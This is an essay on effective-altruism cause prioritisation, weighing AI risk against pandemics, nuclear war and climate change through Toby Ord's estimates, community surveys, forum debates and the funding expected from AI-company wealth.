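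None of this shows how much AI risk will get compared with other causes. One per cent of the $136 billion would equal about three-quarters of what the funders listed above expected to spend on AI safety in 2026, so even a small share could transform the field. A small share could also transform biosecurity or nuclear security, where budgets are smaller. But people who got rich from AI may prefer to give to other causes. Pollard quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who sees a rare chance to reduce extreme poverty, and the head of a wild animal charity, who expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy.

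Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. He was counting all kinds of giving and assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public.

Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some of the founders' shares may stay locked up until November 2027. The expected money is already affecting grants, though. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell partly because it expected much more funding for global health to follow, and Berger has said Coefficient Giving wants to spend faster because of the coming wealth.

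## The argument over whether AI gets too much weight

Many EAs put AI first because they think it is the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe this century. The best-known estimates of these risks come from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord reviewed them in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*.

| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years (2020) | Change by 2024 |
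|---|---|---|
| AI with goals its makers did not intend | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Pandemics, chiefly engineered ones | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |

Ord gave no new numbers, because his old estimates were heavily rounded and he thought none had changed much. Those estimates put the risk from AI at three times the risk from pandemics and 100 times the risk from nuclear war. But a nuclear war that killed billions would not count towards the nuclear estimate if civilisation later recovered, and Ord knew of no scientific account of how today's arsenals could kill everyone.

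Climate risk fell partly because emissions are heading for the lower half of the range that scientists considered. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also narrowed its likely range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Most of the existential risk lay in the extreme cases, which now look less likely.

The war in Ukraine raised nuclear risk, as did the prospect of a new arms race, since the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also left the field.

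Ord welcomed governments' new interest in AI but worried about the race between the largest technology companies. He was somewhat reassured that language models, unlike the game-playing systems he had written about in 2020, were not inherently agents pursuing a goal. He still expected people to build agents out of them, and developers have since done so.

EAs' ratings did not follow these changes. Ten months after the talk, nuclear security got its lowest rating in the EA Survey, although Ord thought the danger had grown. The low rating isn't necessarily a mistake, because even if nuclear risk had doubled to 2 in 1,000, it would still be a fiftieth of Ord's figure for AI.

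### Why the biggest risk may not be the best use of money

Ord's estimates cover only the scale of each problem, not its neglectedness or tractability. The example below uses his risk figures with invented budgets and guesses about progress. Risks are in chances per million.

| | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed by solving 1% of the problem | 1,000 | 333 | 10 |
| Current budget | $1 billion | $200 million | $40 million |
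| Budget increase from an extra $1 million | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Share of problem solved per 1% budget increase | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| **Risk removed by the extra $1 million** | **2.0** | **3.3** | **2.5** |

The last row comes from multiplying the first, third and fourth. For AI, that is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 2.0.

AI is by far the largest risk here, but it is the worst place to spend the next million. Pandemic work beats it because its budget is smaller. Nuclear work also has a smaller budget, but it beats AI only if money goes five times as far there. That might happen just after a big funder leaves, when a small grant can keep experienced people from changing careers.

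If money for AI were twice as effective as the table assumes, AI would score 4.0 and come first, and nobody knows how effective that money is to within a factor of two. People who accept all of Ord's estimates can therefore still disagree about where to give.

### Early doubts about the estimates

Some EAs doubted the estimates themselves. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* repeats his warning that they give only the right order of magnitude, and adds that readers may anchor on them too strongly. *Critical review of The Precipice* challenges the figures for AI and engineered pandemics in particular.

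One reply is that even much smaller risks would be far too high, and that both problems are neglected. This is a good reason to do some work on AI, but not to put it first. If the true figure for AI were 1 in 100 and the other estimates were right, pandemics would be more than three times as dangerous as AI.

### Are climate change and nuclear war underrated?

The EA Forum version of Ord's talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, set off a long argument in the comments. One commenter thought he had been too cheerful about climate change. Between its 2014 and 2022 assessments, the IPCC had lowered the temperatures at which it expected severe harm, by about a degree for some kinds of harm. The world may warm less than people feared, but each degree may do more harm. The commenter still expected the good news to outweigh the bad, but Ord called the point a serious negative update and said that "mixed"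 might be a better summary for climate too.

Even so, this would only bring climate change back to about 1 in 1,000. The stronger, indirect case for prioritizing climate change is that countries under less strain from heat and scarcity may cooperate more easily, including on AI. That is plausible, but nobody in the debate estimated the size of the effect, and it would have to be large to close a hundredfold gap.

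The sharpest challenge on nuclear war was that its risk had been overestimated. A commenter called Vasco put the yearly chance of human extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, more than 800,000 times lower than the yearly existential risk implied by Ord's estimate. Vasco argued partly from past wars, which become rarer so quickly as death tolls rise that a war killing everybody looks almost impossible.

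Others replied that no model of nuclear war deserves that much trust. If there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, and the true yearly risk in that case is one in a million, that possibility alone adds a yearly risk of one in 100 million, about 1,700 times Vasco's figure. Vasco answered that a model that predicts something so far outside the historical record should get very little weight in the first place, and compared it to a model in which a person might grow tall enough to reach the Sun. Another commenter pointed out that biology and physics rule out such a person for many separate reasons. The case against extinction by war, by contrast, depends heavily on a curve fitted to past deaths.

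The critics have the stronger argument, since a few centuries of data on war deaths can't support odds of more than 100 billion to one. But their argument doesn't rank nuclear security above AI, because uncertainty about models also keeps estimates of AI risk high, and AI risk has no historical record.

### Discontent and social pressure

Another objection is that EAs favour AI because the people around them do. Newcomers to the EA Forum have complained of a "wall of AI", and one counted at least six AI threads among the 11 on the front page. People may adopt the priorities of the movement's funders and senior figures, while those who disagree drift away and stop answering surveys.

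Longer-standing members replied that AI is more fun to argue about online than malaria, and that global health still gets a great deal of EA money. A forum's front page is a poor guide to priorities, but their reply doesn't address the point about people leaving.

A year after the collapse of FTX, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, asked 398 people about their satisfaction with EA, and 304 gave reasons for being dissatisfied. Of those 304, 22% gave the choice of causes as a very important reason, and 16% specifically mentioned too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. These were largely the same people, so the two figures shouldn't be added. Leadership, diversity and scandals each drew 18% to 20%.

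The 16% comes to about 49 people, or one in eight of everyone who took the survey. The true share of unhappy members could be higher, because some people may have agreed without writing it down and others had already left. It could also be lower, since Moss and colleagues recruited partly through a forum post, and the people who came that way had more complaints.

About 250 people who spent more than five hours a week on an EA cause answered a different set of questions in 2024. Roughly 35% disagreed that the movement's shift towards longtermist causes was good, and 30% agreed. About 45% opposed making those causes EA's primary focus, and 25% favoured it. The respondents also rated AI and other existential risks as less promising than global health and animal welfare.

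This conflicts with the much larger EA Survey, in which the most involved people rate AI and biosecurity highest. The wording may explain part of the difference. Someone could want AI to get more money than any other cause and still not want EA to have a "primary focus", and "promising" may suggest a young field with room to grow. The smaller sample may also have included different kinds of people.

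The survey's most useful finding is that respondents greatly overestimated how keen other EAs were on longtermist causes. Someone who wrongly believes that nearly everyone else agrees about AI may not voice their doubts, which can lead others to make the same mistake. This makes social pressure a more plausible influence on the ratings, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their rating because of it.

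### Do short timelines make other work pointless?

By 2025, some EAs expected powerful AI so soon that they thought work on anything else, including preventing nuclear war, was close to useless. An EA Forum debate that July covered three versions of this argument.

The optimistic argument for prioritizing AI is that superintelligent AI, if it does what people want, will solve the other problems better than people can. But work on those problems still does good in the meantime. An insecticide-treated bed net lasts about three years, so a donor has little reason to wait before funding nets unless they expect AI to deal with malaria before the nets wear out.

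Many problems also need more than a clever solution. Good HIV drugs exist, but American politicians have withdrawn much of the money and infrastructure that got them to patients. Disarmament looks even harder for AI to solve alone, because rival governments would have to agree and each would have AI working for its own side.

Pessimists about AI argue that if it kills everyone, nothing else people do now will have mattered. A nuclear war could also wipe out the benefits of most other work, yet few people conclude that everyone should drop what they're doing to prevent one. A 10% chance of an AI catastrophe reduces the expected value of other work by only about a tenth, while a 90% chance reduces it by about nine-tenths, so the argument is much stronger for people who are nearly certain of disaster.

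A more cautious version of the argument is that AI will change the world so unpredictably that EAs should save their money and wait. But AI safety work faces the same uncertainty, since it has to prepare for systems and laws that don't exist yet. Waiting also drives experts out of a field, as happened in nuclear arms control after the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding it.

Predictions of total upheaval have been wrong before. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1951 that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end in extinction, barbarism or a single world government. Diplomacy and conventional armies still mattered after the atomic bomb, and it would have been a mistake to stop working on them in 1951.

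Commenters accepted much of this but thought it missed the main reason for favouring AI. They argued that work on AI could be worth more than other work even if the other work kept all its value. In their terms, AI may *outweigh* other causes without *undercutting* them. Defenders of other causes replied that they had never meant to compare the total value of each field, and doubted that work on AI would be worth more in every comparison.

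One commenter suggested a middle position, in which AI reduces the value of other work by 50–90%. In the example above, even a 50% reduction would cut the score for pandemic work from 3.3 to about 1.7, below AI's 2.0. But no single reduction applies to every project, and AI makes some projects more valuable.

The argument that other work is useless therefore fails, but the argument that AI outweighs it may still be right. To settle that question, EAs would need real figures for budgets and progress in place of the invented ones in the example.

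### When AI helps to cause a pandemic

Biosecurity is the clearest case of a cause that AI could make more important. Ord warned that language models could help people learn to make and release dangerous pathogens. Very few people want to do that, but the chance that someone will increases as more people become able to.

Suppose one person in 100,000 would release a deadly pathogen if they knew how. If 1,000 people know how, the chance that at least one of them would do it is about 1%. If AI raises the number to 10,000, the chance is about 9.5%.

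AI also changes which precautions are worthwhile. As long as lack of knowledge is the main obstacle for attackers, restricting the sale of ingredients for biological weapons does only modest good. If AI supplies that knowledge, getting the ingredients becomes the main obstacle, and restricting their sale does much more good.

AI risk and biosecurity overlap, which makes the survey's options harder to interpret. Someone whose greatest fear is a pandemic created with AI's help could give a 5 to AI risk, to biosecurity or to both. Stopping a model from giving dangerous advice sounds like AI safety, while cleaner indoor air and early detection of new viruses sound like biosecurity, but all three reduce the same risk.

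Between 2022 and 2024, the rating for AI rose and the rating for biosecurity fell slightly. Some respondents may simply have started to count a danger they had seen as a biosecurity problem as an AI problem. The survey had no question about this, so the number who did is unknown.

One commenter in the debate over AI timelines proposed raising funding for AI, keeping it steady for nuclear and pandemic work, and cutting poverty, animal and climate projects that take a long time to produce results. The commenter also believed that funding for existential risks other than AI had already fallen dramatically. If funders have one fixed budget for all existential risks, every extra dollar for AI comes out of nuclear or pandemic work, even where AI has made that work more urgent.

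### Should EA narrow its focus or widen it?

Critics also worried in 2025 that EAs had stopped comparing causes. People who had once called themselves effective altruists now said only that they worked on AI safety, and 80,000 Hours had made AI its focus. The critics, who didn't deny that AI mattered, feared that people who no longer asked what does the most good would lose the ability to tell important AI work from trivial work, since "AI safety" can also cover petty scams and copyright.

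The critics also worried about organisations that play down their concern about extinction to win allies in government, planning to use the influence later. One reply on the EA Forum described three ways this could go wrong: an organisation might keep collecting influence and never use it, it might hire people who gradually change its aims, or its staff might start chasing what impresses their new colleagues. The commenter guessed that the third was the most common, but didn't think staying small was the answer. The critics accepted that dropping the EA label can be sensible. The evidence on both sides is mostly anecdotal.

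In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, Will MacAskill (2025), one of the movement's founders, also wanted EAs to keep comparing causes, but he drew a different conclusion. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as an expert) to transform society. He rejected both letting EA fade away and returning to its original causes. He wanted EA to help the whole transition to AGI go well, which includes problems that AI safety usually leaves out, such as the welfare of AI systems, AI-driven persuasion and the use of AI to seize power.

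His case rests largely on how neglected the other problems are. Hardly anyone is preparing to work on them, while AI safety already has training programmes and some technical researchers can start on about $1 million a year, including shares. He suggested that about 15% of people in EA should work mainly on causes outside the traditional ones, with the share later rising to 30% or more. He admitted that these fields have few organisations to join, so most people would have to wait. He also accepted that his main arguments would seem weak to anyone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely.

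His illustrative list of 16 areas keeps global health, factory farming, AI safety and biorisk but omits nuclear war and climate change. He wasn't proposing to drop those two, since neither is on his list of EA's current main causes, but their omission is notable because his plan was meant to widen EA's interests.

In the comments, Nick Laing objected that MacAskill was judging the movement by its ideas and overlooking its practical work. He cited the $310 million GiveWell had raised in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy, and argued that people who have spent years building skills in one field shouldn't rush to the next. MacAskill agreed that the achievements were real. But he expected more change in the next two decades than in the past two centuries, and thought it would be surprising if the right priorities stayed the same throughout.

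That is a good reason to keep reviewing priorities. Laing's point still matters when deciding how fast to act on those reviews, because a biosecurity expert who retrains for a field with no jobs may do less good for years.

### Is EA too close to AI companies?

In 2026 the loudest criticism was about EA's ties to the companies building AI. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to these companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and wants humanists to lead instead. Émile Torres (2026), a hostile critic who considers EA a cult, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* and expects the IPO to bring EA billions of dollars. Anthropic's founders haven't decided who will receive most of the money they have promised to give.

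Some of the ties are clear, however. Joe Carlsmith spent more than six years at Open Philanthropy, where he led the team that studied how much weight the organization should give AI. He announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. People who might one day work for a company, or receive grants from its staff, have a reason to judge it leniently, though Carlsmith's move doesn't show that his earlier research was biased.

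Worrying about conflicts of interest is different from thinking that AI gets too much weight. People who think AI is overweighted want money and people to move to other causes, while someone worried about conflicts of interest may think AI is the greatest danger of all and want EAs to oppose AI companies harder.

The day before Anthropic's flotation, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, led a public statement criticising the risks the company was taking. More than 1,000 people had signed it by late November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Meanwhile, the Trump administration was attacking EA for promoting AI "doom", as Forlini (2026) reported in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.

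A donor who shares Williams's concern could therefore give more to AI safety, as long as the money goes to groups that don't depend on AI companies, while one who thinks AI gets too much weight would be more likely to fund nuclear arms control or pandemic defences.
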